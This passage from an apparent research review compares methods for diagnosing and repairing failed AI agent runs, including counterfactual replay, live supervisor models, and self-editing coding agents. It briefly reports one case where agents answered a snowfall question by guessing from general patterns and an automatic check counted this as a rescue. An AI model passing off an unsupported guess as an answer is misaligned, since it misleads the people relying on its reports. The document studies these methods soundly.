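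The number of continuations grows with the length of the run. Testing three replacements at every step of the nine-step refund run, with five continuations each, takes 135 continuations, and five placebo continuations per step add another 45. The same plan takes 540 continuations for the median failed coding run, which has 27 steps. A developer can reduce this number by having a judge choose a few likely steps first, but replay then cannot find a cause at a step the judge left out.

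Even an extensive search covers only a few of the possible replacements. In the late-delivery run, looking up one order at step 34 raised the success rate by 60 points, while looking up another raised it by only 20. A failed replacement therefore doesn't rule out the step as a cause of the failure. A replacement can also succeed for the wrong reason if it gives the agent information it could not have found out. Canale and Soulis limit this by deleting or shortening the free text in each replacement action, so that a diagnosing model cannot send the agent instructions.

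A successful replacement also doesn't have to be at the step where the trouble began. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score accepts a correction at any step that makes the run succeed, so for the refund agent both step 4 and step 9 could count.

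## Whether a diagnosis rescues the failed run

Counterfactual replay lets researchers score a diagnosis by whether its correction makes the failed run succeed. Reported rescue rates range from about 1% to more than 50%. Much of that spread probably comes from which failures researchers choose and how they count rescues, not from the quality of the diagnoses.

### What one replacement action can do

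Canale and Soulis gave 13 models 62 failed runs from their simulated back office, averaging 66 steps each. They showed the models the agent's instructions, its tools and the whole run. They also told them that the run had failed an automatic check, but not what the check had found. Each model had to choose one step and an action to replace it. The model's score is the agent's success rate minus the success rate with a placebo, in percentage points.

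Grok 4.7, from xAI, scored highest, at 51.3 points above placebo. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, scored lowest, at 32.3. Because the experiment used only 62 failures, each score has a 95% range of about 10 points either way. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The experiment is good evidence that current models can rescue many runs of this kind, but it doesn't show which model is best at it.

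Some failures were much easier to rescue than others. When the agent had left out both a refund and a complete email, a replacement added 73.5 points on average across the models. When the check had found three or more kinds of fault, a replacement added only 13.4, presumably because one action can rarely undo several separate mistakes. For five of the 62 failures, no model succeeded in any continuation.

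Failures with several faults are common elsewhere too. *AgentTether* (2026) describes 78 failed runs by a banking agent, 76% of which violated more than one required check. The first violation came a median of four required steps before the final failure and was followed by an average of 3.2 more. Correcting the first violation can prevent all the later ones only if it caused them.

A model can also rescue a run without working out the right answer. In the refund example, it could make the agent open the current policy at step 4 or pay $120 at step 9, and only the payment requires knowing the amount. Canale and Soulis tested both kinds of replacement. Making the agent read something it had skipped added 41.1 points, and redoing the faulty operation added 46.5, though the two gains were measured on different sets of failures.

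A clearer example comes from the 33 failures in which part of the information was in pictures, such as photographed forms. Two of the 13 models could not process images, yet they scored 42.4 and 39.4 points on these failures, against an average of 39.3 for all 13. In 17 of the 33 runs, the agent had never opened an image, so a model only had to get the agent to open one.

These rates may not carry over to other agents. All 62 failures came from small models running without extended reasoning on two kinds of task in one simulated business, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 41 of them. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but it passed 92% of the tasks on the first attempt. It failed repeatedly on only three tasks, and usually succeeded on those when the researchers replayed the runs. Nobody yet knows whether a strong agent's persistent failures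 are as easy to rescue.

The comparison between diagnosing models is also uneven. At their highest reasoning setting, the Claude models could use up the whole output limit before answering, so Canale and Soulis ran them at a lower setting. When they raised both the limit and the setting for Claude Haiku 5.5, its score rose from 32.3 to 47.4 points, which would have moved it from last place to fourth.

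### Naming the usual step and repairing the run

Canale and Soulis would have ranked the models differently if they had scored them on agreement about the step. To measure agreement, they compared each model's choice with the step that the other models chose most often for that failure, not with a human label. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Chose the most common step | Rank by agreement | Points above placebo | Rank by repair |
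|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87% | 1 | 42.9 | 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 2 | 45.2 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 79% | 3 | 51.3 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 9 | 36.1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% | 11 | 47.1 | 4 |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the time, agreed with the other models most often but ranked eighth at repair. Across all 13 models, the agreement and repair rankings had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical order. This probably understates the connection, because the repair ranking is unreliable. When the researchers randomly split the failures in half, the repair rankings from the two halves had an average correlation of only 0.47.

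The step models named most often was a good place to intervene. Replacing the action there added 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 at other steps. Agreement on a step is therefore some evidence that intervening there will help, but a model can name that step and still propose an action that doesn't help.

Always choosing the last step matched up to 96% of the labels on one set of service runs, but it works much less well for repairing runs. When Canale and Soulis forced GPT-6.1 Sol to replace the last step of every run, leaving it free to choose the new action, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points. It still rescued some runs because the agent usually declares the task finished in the last step, and replacing that declaration gives it a chance to do something it had left out. When the 13 models chose the last step on their own, the agent went on to succeed 90% of the time, mostly in runs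 that were missing only one action at the end.

A developer who asks the same model twice may also get two different diagnoses. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, diagnosed all 62 failures twice and chose the same step 74% of the time. Its overall scores were close, at 37.1 and 33.5 points, but the effect of its diagnosis on an individual failure differed by an average of 21 points between attempts. Part of that difference is noise from using only five continuations. Even so, a model's average score is a poor guide to how much to trust its diagnosis of a particular failure.

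### Intervening before the mistake

A model diagnosing a failed run knows that something went wrong. Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could step in during a run, without knowing whether it would fail. Five models supervised the same 62 failing runs, mixed with 25 that were going to succeed. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action. It could intervene only once per run.

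Four of the supervisors had also diagnosed the failures afterwards:

| Model | After the run | During the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 |

Only GPT-6.1 Sol showed a clear difference, scoring 14.5 points lower when it intervened during the run than when it chose a step afterwards, with a 95% range of 5 to 23. The restriction to irreversible actions explains little of this gap, because it could also have intervened live at 90% of the steps it chose afterwards. But 81% of its live interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. In 40% of the runs, it also intervened at an earlier step than the one it chose afterwards, so the agent still had to make the later decision by itself and could repeat its mistake.

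The fifth supervisor was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the model that had produced most of the failures. It scored 43.5 points on the failing runs, close to the best. It had worked without extended reasoning as the agent, but wrote an average of 8,660 tokens at each check as the supervisor. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more reasoning, which a developer could also get by letting the agent reason for longer. Canale and Soulis did not test that alternative.

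Interventions in runs that were going well did little harm here. GPT-6 Luna interrupted eight of the 25 successful runs and the others each interrupted one to three, but the agent nearly always finished the task anyway. False alarms could do much more harm in a system where an unnecessary refund or email counts as a serious error.

### Comparing feedback with another attempt

Luan and colleagues compared six ways of rescuing the 536 SymFail failures by teams of agents on web tasks, to test whether feedback helps more than another attempt. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran all the agents and repair methods.

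Three methods restart the whole task up to three times and stop at the first success. A plain rerun gives the agents no information about the failure. In self-reflection, the agents see their failed answer and look for possible mistakes before starting again. In the critic method, a separate agent reviews the answer and gives advice.

The other three methods replay the recorded run up to one event and intervene there once. One picks a random event, one the last event, and one a suspicious event. To find a suspicious event, fixed rules and a judge check each new event for four symptoms: the agents violate a constraint, repeat themselves, carry on despite an unresolved error, or act in a way that conflicts with their plan or its results. If the judge's suspicion score passes a threshold, the system stops the run, restores the earlier steps and adds an instruction that fits the symptom. If the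 agents repeat themselves, for example, the instruction is to take an action that makes progress.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | 3 | 6.9% |
| Self-reflection | 3 | 4.3% |
| Critic | 3 | 3.7% |
| Random event | 1 | 3.7% |
| Last event | 1 | 1.3% |
| Suspicious event | 1 | 20.2% |

The suspicious-event method rescued about 108 runs, while three plain reruns rescued 37. It also did best for each of the three multi-agent systems, so the result does not depend on one design.

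Luan and colleagues can't tell whether the improvement came from where they intervened or from the instruction they gave, because the interventions at random and last events differed in both place and instruction, and lacked information about the symptom. To separate the two effects, they would need to give the symptom-based instruction at a random event and a general instruction at the suspicious one. All 536 runs had failed, so the comparison also doesn't show how often the method would interrupt a run that was going well.

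Self-reflection and criticism did no better than plain reruns. One likely reason is that both worked from the failed answer, which may not reveal where the run went wrong. Even correct advice may lose its effect if it is given at the start, because the agent has to keep following it for the rest of the task. *AgentTether* notes that this can mean more than 20 tool calls, during which the advice competes with tool outputs and other instructions.

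A rescue can also be wrong in a way that the automatic check misses. In one SymFail task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The web pages they retrieved lacked the necessary observations. After self-reflection and after criticism, the agents reported that they could not determine the rate, and the check counted both runs as failures. In a plain rerun, they answered 30% but admitted relying on general historical patterns. The check counted this guess as a rescue even though the agents still lacked the evidence.

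Reruns can also turn successes into failures. This happened in about half of Luan and colleagues' reruns of successful runs. Rerunning only known failures avoids this loss, but outside a test, developers often don't know which runs have failed.

*AgentDebug* describes a system that looks for the root error in a failed run and gives the agent corrective feedback. On household, research and shopping tasks, this feedback improved task success by 26% in relative terms, which would mean, for example, a rise from 50% to 63%.

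*AgentDebugX* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues) presents a toolkit that detects a failure, diagnoses it over several rounds and then reruns the task with the diagnosis. The toolkit reran each of 73 failed tasks once and rescued 13. The tasks came from GAIA, the set of research questions behind many of the Who&When runs. Three other self-correction methods rescued four to six tasks each. The 13 rescues raised the agent's overall accuracy from 55.8% to 63.6%.

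According to Canale and Soulis, neither AgentDebug nor AgentDebugX reports a placebo replay from the same step. The comparison with other self-correction methods is useful, but it doesn't show how many of the 73 tasks the agent would have solved on a plain rerun. In SymFail, plain reruns rescued more failures than either feedback method, so beating other kinds of feedback may be easier than beating a plain rerun.

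### How many rescues are luck

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis and test it by changing the run. They first reread 29 of the GAIA runs in Who&When and found the labels doubtful in 14. In nine of those, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own plan and error, so no single step could account for the whole failure.

DoVer divides a failed run into attempts and asks a language model for one suspected error in each. It then edits the plan or a message from the agent that directs the others, and lets the agents continue from there. Ma and colleagues ran each edited attempt three times. They used Magentic-One for web research and AG2, another multi-agent framework, for the grade-school mathematics problems in GSMPlus.

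| Tasks | Edited attempts | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, from Who&When | 72 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% |

These are shares of continuations rather than failed tasks, so a task with several attempts counts several times. They also leave out tasks for which DoVer proposed no edit, including 73 of the 214 failed mathematics problems.

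On the web research tasks, Ma and colleagues also judged each hypothesis. They considered it confirmed if at least two of the three continuations succeeded, and refuted if the continuations mostly failed and the agents carried out the edit at least twice without making much progress. Of 234 hypotheses, the tests confirmed 49, partly confirmed 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not do what the edit asked.

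One refuted hypothesis blamed the web-browsing agent for failing to find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which it had already done, and the run failed again. The test exposed a diagnosis that could have misled a developer, though a failed edit doesn't rule out the step as the cause.

Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two self-correction methods on 26 failed GAIA tasks, and neither method rescued any. Both methods acted only after the agents had given their final answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of a good diagnosis from the benefit of intervening earlier. The researchers also report no placebo replay, so the confirmed hypotheses are open to doubt. An agent with a 50% chance of recovering without any edit would succeed in at least two of three continuations half the time, so a worthless hypothesis would often be confirmed.

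*MASIF* (Huang, Narechania and Sinha, 2026) compares how often local errors appear in successful and failed runs on some of the same tasks. These errors, such as a failed download or a pointless click, did not seem to decide a run's outcome by themselves. A language model found at least one in 54% of 258 successful runs and 75% of 1,570 failed ones. Failed runs were therefore only about 1.4 times as likely to contain such an error, so finding one in a failed run is weak evidence that it caused the failure. Two people reviewed 73 of the flagged errors and both accepted 64, but they also found 21 that the model had missed.

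Huang and colleagues then tested the effect of correcting these errors. They took 50 failed runs from each of seven combinations of agents and tasks and restored them to the point of each error. In one set of continuations they kept the original step, and in the other they replaced it with a correction written by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Agents and tasks | Rescued with original step | Rescued with correction | Gain in points |
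|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, exam questions | 1.0% | 47.2% | +46.2 |
| AG2, exam questions | 1.0% | 42.0% | +41.0 |
| ChatDev, exam questions | 8.0% | 35.8% | +27.8 |
| AG2, olympiad problems | 28.0% | 51.0% | +23.0 |
| AG2, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% | +7.3 |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% | +4.9 |
| MrlX, difficult web research | 9.5% | 5.8% | −3.7 |

The last three gains are not distinguishable from zero. The first four are large, which is surprising for errors that supposedly did not decide the outcome. Some of those errors probably mattered more than they appeared to.

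Gemini may also have solved the task itself. The exam questions are multiple choice and may need only a few steps of reasoning, so a corrected step from a strong model could contain most or all of the answer. A placebo shows how often the agents recover by chance, but not how much they gain from having a stronger model take one of their turns. The researchers could measure that gain by having Gemini rewrite, in the same runs, a step with no known error.

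Corrections also carried some risk. When Huang and colleagues replayed successful MetaGPT runs from a step containing a local error, 98% succeeded again with the original step and 92% with the corrected one.

Luck could account for much of DoVer's 49% recovery rate on GSMPlus with AG2, because the agents recovered in 42% of placebo replays, which gave them no correction. Luck probably explains much less of DoVer's 17.6% to 27.5% on GAIA with Magentic-One, where the agents recovered in fewer than 3% of placebo replays. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the two teams used different models, runs and restart points.

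### Why the rates differ so much

The rescue rate depends partly on how difficult the task is for the agent. In DoVer's mathematics experiment, the agents had originally solved all but 214 of 2,400 problems, so many of the failures were probably near misses that a second try could fix. Such failures raise the rescue rate without making the diagnosis more valuable. Canale and Soulis excluded them in advance by keeping only failures from which the agent rarely recovered. In their experiment, Grok 4.7's replacements led to success in 55.8% of continuations, and the placebo accounted for only 4.5 points of that. Huang and colleagues' corrections had a similar success rate with AG2 on GSMPlus, 49.4%, but the original steps accounted for 42.1 points of it.

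How often a correction rescues a failed run also depends on which model supplies it. In the SymFail experiment, the model behind the failing agents also judged the events and ran the repairs. In the simulated back office, large models or models with long reasoning corrected small agents that did not use extended reasoning. The SymFail setup is probably closer to the situation of a developer whose production agent already runs on the strongest model available, because no stronger model exists to diagnose its failures.

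Researchers also count rescues differently. SymFail counts a plain rerun as a rescue if any of up to three attempts succeeds. DoVer's rate and the scores from the simulated back office are averages over all continuations, so an edit that works once in three tries counts as a third of a success. If each independent attempt had a 10% chance of recovering by luck, averaging would give a rate of 10%, but counting any success in three attempts would give 27% (1 − 0.9³).

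Some failed runs can't be rescued by editing a message or action. Canale and Soulis used a solver program to check that every kind of task they generated was possible, so the agent could always find what it needed. On the open web, a page may not contain the data, as in the Chicago question, or the agent may not have the right tool. In one GAIA run, DoVer told the web-browsing agent to jump to the foot of an article, where there was a link to a scientific paper. The agent had no tool for jumping there, so it scrolled down one page instead. Ma and colleagues traced several inconclusive tests to this missing tool and to the agent's inability to read PDF files. After they added the tool and changed how the agent handled PDFs, DoVer's edits solved three tasks on which its tests had been inconclusive.

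## Whether a diagnosis improves the agent on later tasks

DoVer's developers gave the web-browsing agent a tool it had lacked, and every later run could use it. A lasting change to the agent is riskier than a rescue because it can break tasks the agent already does well. For example, if a fix stopped a refund agent from finding old policies, the agent would mishandle orders that still fall under the old terms.

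A developer also has to distinguish real defects from chance failures in a single run. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that revise their own scaffolds, describes two ways to do this: looking for errors that recur across many tasks, and comparing passing and failing runs of the same task.

An agent may score higher after an edit even if the diagnosis didn't help. Any other failure might have led to an equally good edit, or the developer may have tried many edits and kept the one that happened to work.

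### Measuring the effect of an edit

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, proposes three measurements that help separate these possibilities. An editor, usually a language model, sees one failure of an agent and revises the agent's instructions or code. The revised agent then attempts the tasks again. If e is the failure that the editor saw, and Y is 1 for each task where the revised agent succeeds and 0 where it fails, then for each edit

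d = Y(e) − average Y over the agent's other failures

c = average Y over the other failures in e's category − average Y over failures in other categories

Δ = (failures repaired − successes broken) / number of tasks

Directedness is the average of d over many edits, category-level spread is the average of c, and net score change is the average of Δ.

Suppose the refund agent handles 100 test requests and fails 11. The editor sees the failure with the opened headphones and adds an instruction to check dates. The revised agent handles that request correctly, along with 3 of the 10 other failures, so d is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Four of the 10 other failures also involved an old document, and the edit fixes two of them. It fixes one of the remaining six, so c is 0.50 − 0.17 = 0.33. But the agent now wastes steps looking for dates on documents that have none, and it fails 6 of the 89 requests it used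 to handle correctly. The net score change is (4 − 6)/100, a loss of 2 percentage points, even though the edit fixed the failure that prompted it and helped with similar ones.

Measuring directedness requires drawing the failure at random. If the edit does not depend on which failure was drawn, the revised agent should be as likely to succeed on the drawn task as on any other task the old agent failed.

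### Self-editing coding agents

He applied the measurements to public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents and has agents edit their code. For many of the edits, the system picks a task the agent failed. OpenAI's o1 reads the log of that failure, including the results of hidden tests, and proposes an improvement, which a coding agent then implements.

The logs allowed the comparison for 145 edits. The revised agents solved the task that prompted the edit 8.3% of the time and the old agents' other failed tasks 11.6% of the time, a difference of −3.3 points (95% range −8.2 to +2.0). With this much data, the test would have detected an 8-point advantage on the task that prompted the edit 89% of the time, so a large advantage is unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

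The system's design may explain the result. The system prompted o1 to propose improvements that were not specific to the failed task, and the coding agent that implemented them never saw the failure. Early in one run, three failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent edit a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files, a change that could help with almost any task.

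The edits also had small effects on the score. In the main run on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, a typical edit repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The best agent in the archive nevertheless scored 50%. To test whether selection alone could produce this result, He simulated the run with edits that had no effect on average, keeping the system's rules for choosing which agents to build on. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51%. A rising score is therefore not enough evidence that the diagnoses were useful. The simulation does not show that selection produced the real result, because its parameters were set using the same logs. Those logs also come from older models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

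### What editors do with a failed question

In a controlled experiment, an agent answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of instructions, which an editor could rewrite. The agent and the editor were both Qwen3-4B, a small open model. When the agent failed a question, the editor received the question, the agent's answer and the correct answer. The experiment also included a second version of the instructions with three bad rules, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten.

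| Result after revision | Original instructions | Instructions with bad rules |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired the failure shown | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Repaired other failures | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Broke correct answers | 31% | 11% |
| Change in score, in points | −19.0 | +5.4 |

The edits were clearly directed in both cases, but they raised the average score only when the instructions contained bad rules that the editor could remove. Most of the damage to the original instructions came from rewriting a line that told the agent to keep its reasoning short and to format its answer in a certain way. In 58% of the cases where a revision broke a correct answer, the agent ran out of space, used the wrong format or left out the answer line, rather than giving a different answer. A longer limit and more lenient scoring cut the average loss by about half, to 9.8 points.

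Some edits were also based on a misreading of the failure. One bad rule required the agent to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". Of twelve diagnoses of such failures, six attributed the failure to the agent not following the rule, although it had. None of the twelve revisions undid the rule's effect, and two made the rule stricter.

The next experiment tested whether showing the editor a relevant failure improves performance on new questions. For each target failure, the editor saw either that failure, another from the same category, or one from a different category. It could no longer change the answer format. The study included Qwen3-4B, a second small model called Phi-4-mini, and an agent that answers questions about a shop's database by writing short programs. One version of the instructions contained a planted bad rule, and one version of the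 database agent's code contained three planted bugs.

Across whole-text and single-part edits, Qwen3-4B repaired the target failure an average of 20.0 percentage points more often after seeing that failure than after seeing a different one from the same category (95% range 8.5 to 31.8). For Phi-4-mini, the difference was 6.7 points (95% range −0.6 to 14.0), which is not statistically significant.

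The next table shows results when the editor could change only one part of the instructions or code. The held-out columns show the average change in score, in points, on questions no editor had seen.

| Failure shown | Qwen3-4B, target repaired | Qwen3-4B, held-out | Phi-4-mini, target repaired | Phi-4-mini, held-out | Database agent, target repaired | Database agent, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
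| The target | 69% | +1.8 | 35% | −0.4 | 56% | +11.2 |
| Same category | 41% | +1.6 | 32% | +0.6 | 54% | +11.1 |
| Different category | 31% | +1.9 | 29% | +2.1 | 17% | +6.6 |

Seeing the target failure more than doubled Qwen3-4B's repair rate compared with seeing an unrelated failure, but made almost no difference to its performance on new questions. The database agent did better on both repairs and new questions after seeing a failure of the right kind, even when that failure was not the target.

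Part of the benefit came from limiting where the editor could make changes, because He had already chosen the part using knowledge of the target. Given an unrelated failure, Qwen3-4B repaired 65% of the held-out failures caused by the rounding rule when it could edit only the arithmetic instructions, but 8% when it could rewrite everything. Naming the right part to edit can therefore help even without a relevant example of the failure.

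The held-out gains appeared mostly where many failures had a common cause that the editor could fix. For Qwen3-4B, the gains came from edits to the instructions with the rounding rule, while edits to the original instructions lowered the held-out score by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Even without planted bugs, the database agent made systematic mistakes, such as comparing dollars with cents. When the editor saw one of the agent's failures and could change only the relevant part, the agent's held-out score rose by 9.8 points. This is good evidence that a failure can lead to a lasting fix, though the shop is artificial and a developer would first have to find the relevant part.

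He also let Qwen3-4B edit its instructions over eight rounds, and compared this with GEPA, an established method that improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. When the starting instructions included the rounding rule, rewriting all of them raised held-out accuracy by 14.5 points, editing one part raised it by 13.3, and GEPA raised it by 14.4. All three gains came from removing the rule. When he started from the original instructions, no method changed average accuracy by more than 0.6 points. He made only eight attempts with each editing method and four with GEPA, so the experiment could have missed modest differences between the methods.

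### Why a useful diagnosis can have no directedness

Suppose every wrong refund happens because the search tool ranks old documents first. A developer who correctly diagnoses any one of these failures and fixes the ranking will repair all of them. Directedness is then zero, despite the correct diagnosis and complete fix, because the failure the developer saw was no more likely to be repaired than the others.

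He's mathematical model makes this precise. In its simplest case, every failure has one cause, the editor can fix any cause, and fixing a cause repairs all the failures it produced. If πₑ is the share of failures with cause e, and a is the chance that the editor correctly identifies the cause of the failure it sees, then

expected directedness = a × (1 − Σ πₑ²)

Directedness changes with the number of possible causes, even when the editor's skill stays the same. With an editor that is right 80% of the time, it is 0.72 if there are ten equally common causes, 0.40 if there are two, and 0 if there is only one.

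Directedness is also zero if the editor cannot fix the causes, for instance when the model lacks knowledge that no change to the scaffold can supply. A developer can distinguish this case from the earlier one by the score on held-out tasks, which should stay flat here but rise in the earlier case. In the Darwin Gödel Machine logs, about 17% of failures in the main SWE-bench run had a recognizable sign of a scaffold problem, such as an empty answer. The other failures may also have had causes that an edit could fix, so the logs are not enough to determine why directedness was absent.

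### Better prompts from wrong feedback

A prompt can improve even when the feedback used to rewrite it is false. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods in which a language model answers some questions, compares its answers with the correct ones, and uses the comparison to rewrite its prompt. They then repeated this with the correct answers replaced by wrong ones. In arithmetic problems, for example, they added a random number between −10 and 10 to the correct result.

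One study used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on expert-level science questions, logic puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with invented operators. In twelve comparisons, training on wrong answers never led to a significantly lower test score than training on correct ones. Even after ten training passes over the wrong answers, the model did not learn to give them.

The experiment could have missed moderate harm. The researchers ran 30 trials for each version that accepted every new prompt, which gave them a 79% chance of detecting a large effect in any one comparison. They ran only five trials for versions that tested several prompts and kept the best, and the chance was 12%. Leaving out the answers altogether significantly lowered scores on the logic puzzles in the versions that accepted every prompt, but had no detectable effect on the other two datasets.

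Melcer and colleagues think the feedback mostly leads to general advice, such as to reason step by step or answer concisely, and seldom to a lesson from a particular question. False feedback can also help, as it did with one of their best prompts for the logic puzzles. The model had correctly answered "unknown" to a question where one person's honesty was impossible to determine, but a second model, acting as critic, wrongly said the person was telling the truth. The resulting prompt told the model that such puzzles always have definite answers. That is false, but it raised the score because "unknown" was usually the wrong answer.

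These were single questions, not agent runs, but the result is consistent with He's findings for Qwen3-4B, where relevant feedback helped the model repair the target much more than it helped with new questions. To show that a diagnosis caused an improvement, a developer therefore needs to compare it with an equally detailed diagnosis of something else. If both lead to the same improvement, the agent may have needed only a better prompt.

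### Choosing which part to change

In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) trained a system to name a part of the agent that a developer can edit, rather than a step in the run. They tested it on simulated telecom customer service, where the agent had five editable parts: a support procedure, a policy document, an instruction, a system prompt template, and a setting that controls whether it can call several tools at once. The researchers had prepared a replacement for each part in advance.

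To measure the effect of each of the five replacements, DAAF added them one at a time, in random order, on 220 training tasks and reran the task after each addition. This took 5,280 runs. A replacement's effect is the average change in success when it is added, which is a Shapley value like those Shah calculated for steps. DAAF then learned to predict these effects from the record of a run, so it can diagnose a new failure without replays. It can recommend a replacement, recommend no change, or leave the case unresolved.

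The researchers tested it on 114 new tasks: 83 that the agent had originally failed and 31 that it had completed. They compared it with a plain rerun and with a language model that read the full trace and chose among the same replacements.

| Method | Chose a replacement that works | Failures recovered | Successes broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | | 12.0% | |
| Language model | 41.0% | 35.7% | 19.4% |
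| DAAF | 80.7% | 62.7% | 3.2% |

Averaged over three repetitions, DAAF recovered 52 of the 83 failures and broke one of the 31 successes. The language model's recovery rate was 35.7%, slightly below the 37.3% of cases in which a random choice of replacement would have worked.

DAAF probably broke few successes more because of when it intervened than because its edits are safe. The overall success rates imply that about eight of the 31 tasks that had succeeded at first failed on a plain rerun. A method can avoid such losses by recommending no change and keeping the original result.

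The recovery rate also comes from applying each chosen replacement to the task whose failure prompted it. Since the tasks were new, the rate shows that DAAF can diagnose failures it was not trained on. But it doesn't measure how a replacement performs when applied to all tasks, which a developer would want to know before adopting one.

Another result suggests that a broad change can be very effective. When the researchers added the replacement instruction to DAAF's chosen repair, recovery rose from 62.7% to 81.5%, and the share of broken successes did not increase. The other three replacements they added had no clear effect on recovery. The instruction may have been better than the original for most tasks. If so, a developer could have adopted it without diagnosing each failure.

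Yuan and colleagues also found that the effect of one replacement often depends on the others. A replacement changed the outcome in 11% of cases when applied alone and in 31% when combined with others. Some of this is probably noise, because they ran each combination only twice and the unchanged agent often gave a different result on a rerun. Still, a developer who tests possible fixes one at a time could discard one that works only alongside another.

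DAAF cannot help if the needed repair is not among the prepared replacements. In the refund example, someone would have to write a better search ranking or a date-checking instruction before DAAF could recommend either.

### Diagnosing and rewriting a workflow

Other systems write the repair themselves. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one, FlowFixer, in *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference*. It repairs agents that people build by connecting boxes on a screen in platforms such as Dify, Coze and n8n. Each box, or node, does one job, such as calling a model or searching a document store.

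1. A language model writes checks for each node, such as that a travel plan must stay within the user's budget.
2. FlowFixer compares the recorded run with these checks and gives more suspicion to nodes that violate many of them or come early in the workflow.
3. It assigns the suspected node one of sixteen causes, such as a poor prompt or a missing input check, each with a matching repair strategy.
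4. It writes a patch that inserts, removes, replaces, appends or swaps parts of the workflow.
5. It inspects the patched workflow for obvious faults, then runs it on the original input. If the run fails, it tries again until it uses up its budget.

In one case, a question-answering workflow crashed when users typed badly formatted questions. FlowFixer added a node to check the input, but left the next node connected to the old starting point, so the check would have had no effect on it. The inspection caught this, and the second patch connected the nodes correctly.

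FlowFixer had a repair success rate of 71.3% on 443 failures. Six other repair methods had rates between 43.7% and 59.4%, with GEPA at 58.8%. When the researchers removed FlowFixer's list of causes, it still found the right node 80.2% of the time, compared with 84.4% for the full system, but its repair success rate fell to 53.5%. When it located a failure correctly, it also identified the right cause only 54.4% of the time, down from 87.9%. This suggests that knowing the correct location is often not enough to write a good repair, although the list may also have helped by pointing to suitable repair strategies.

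In the 71.3% figure, a repair counts as successful if the workflow passes on the input that had failed, so the figure does not measure improvement on later tasks. Two of the sixteen causes are network trouble and unavailable services, which can disappear without any repair. Rerunning the failed workflows without repairs would show how many failures go away on their own. Testing the repaired workflows on new inputs would show whether a patch such as the format check also rejects valid questions.

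*From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes HarnessFix, which comes closer to a lasting repair by combining diagnoses from several runs. HarnessFix links each suspicious step to the prompt, tool description or code that shaped it, groups recurring problems, and writes a patch limited to the part responsible. It then checks that the patch reduces the problem without causing unacceptable losses elsewhere. On four benchmarks covering research questions, software bugs, everyday apps and command-line tasks, it improved on the original scaffolds by 6.3% to 18.4%.

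The possible repairs came from a review of about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents. About 45% of the records concerned the scaffold, and 29 of the 30 agents had flaws in how they controlled a run, provided tools and kept records. A method that edits only prompts would miss many of these flaws.

A developer can guard against flattering results by deciding in advance what counts as success. In *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), the agent that edits the scaffold must record before testing how much the target tasks should improve and which currently successful tasks must keep succeeding. The new scaffold replaces the old one only if it meets both conditions. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) keeps diagnosis separate from evaluation by diagnosing failures only on development tasks and finalizing the set of allowed interventions before the test begins.

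Adding an explicit diagnosis can make little difference by itself. *RESKILL* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of repairing an agent's written skills in a household simulation and a crafting game. One rewrites the skills directly from the failed run, and another lists possible causes first. Across both benchmarks and three small models, listing the causes first raised the average success rate by only about 0.4 points. In the household simulation, it slightly lowered success for all three models.

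The third method, ReSkill, records which possible cause each patch is meant to address, retests the task, and gives more weight to new explanations if the patch fails. It was 3.3 points better than listing causes alone. The diagnosis seems to have helped more when the system could discard it after a failed test. But each retest used the same task, with up to seven attempts in the household simulation, so these gains also come from rescuing failed tasks and aren't evidence about later ones.

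### Explaining a program's bug to a coding agent

The clearest evidence that the content of a diagnosis can improve a repair comes from ordinary software. In *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (November 2026), Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues gave coding agents explanations of bugs in 12 Python projects and had the agents repair them. The study does not test whether explaining an agent's own failed run helps anyone fix that agent.

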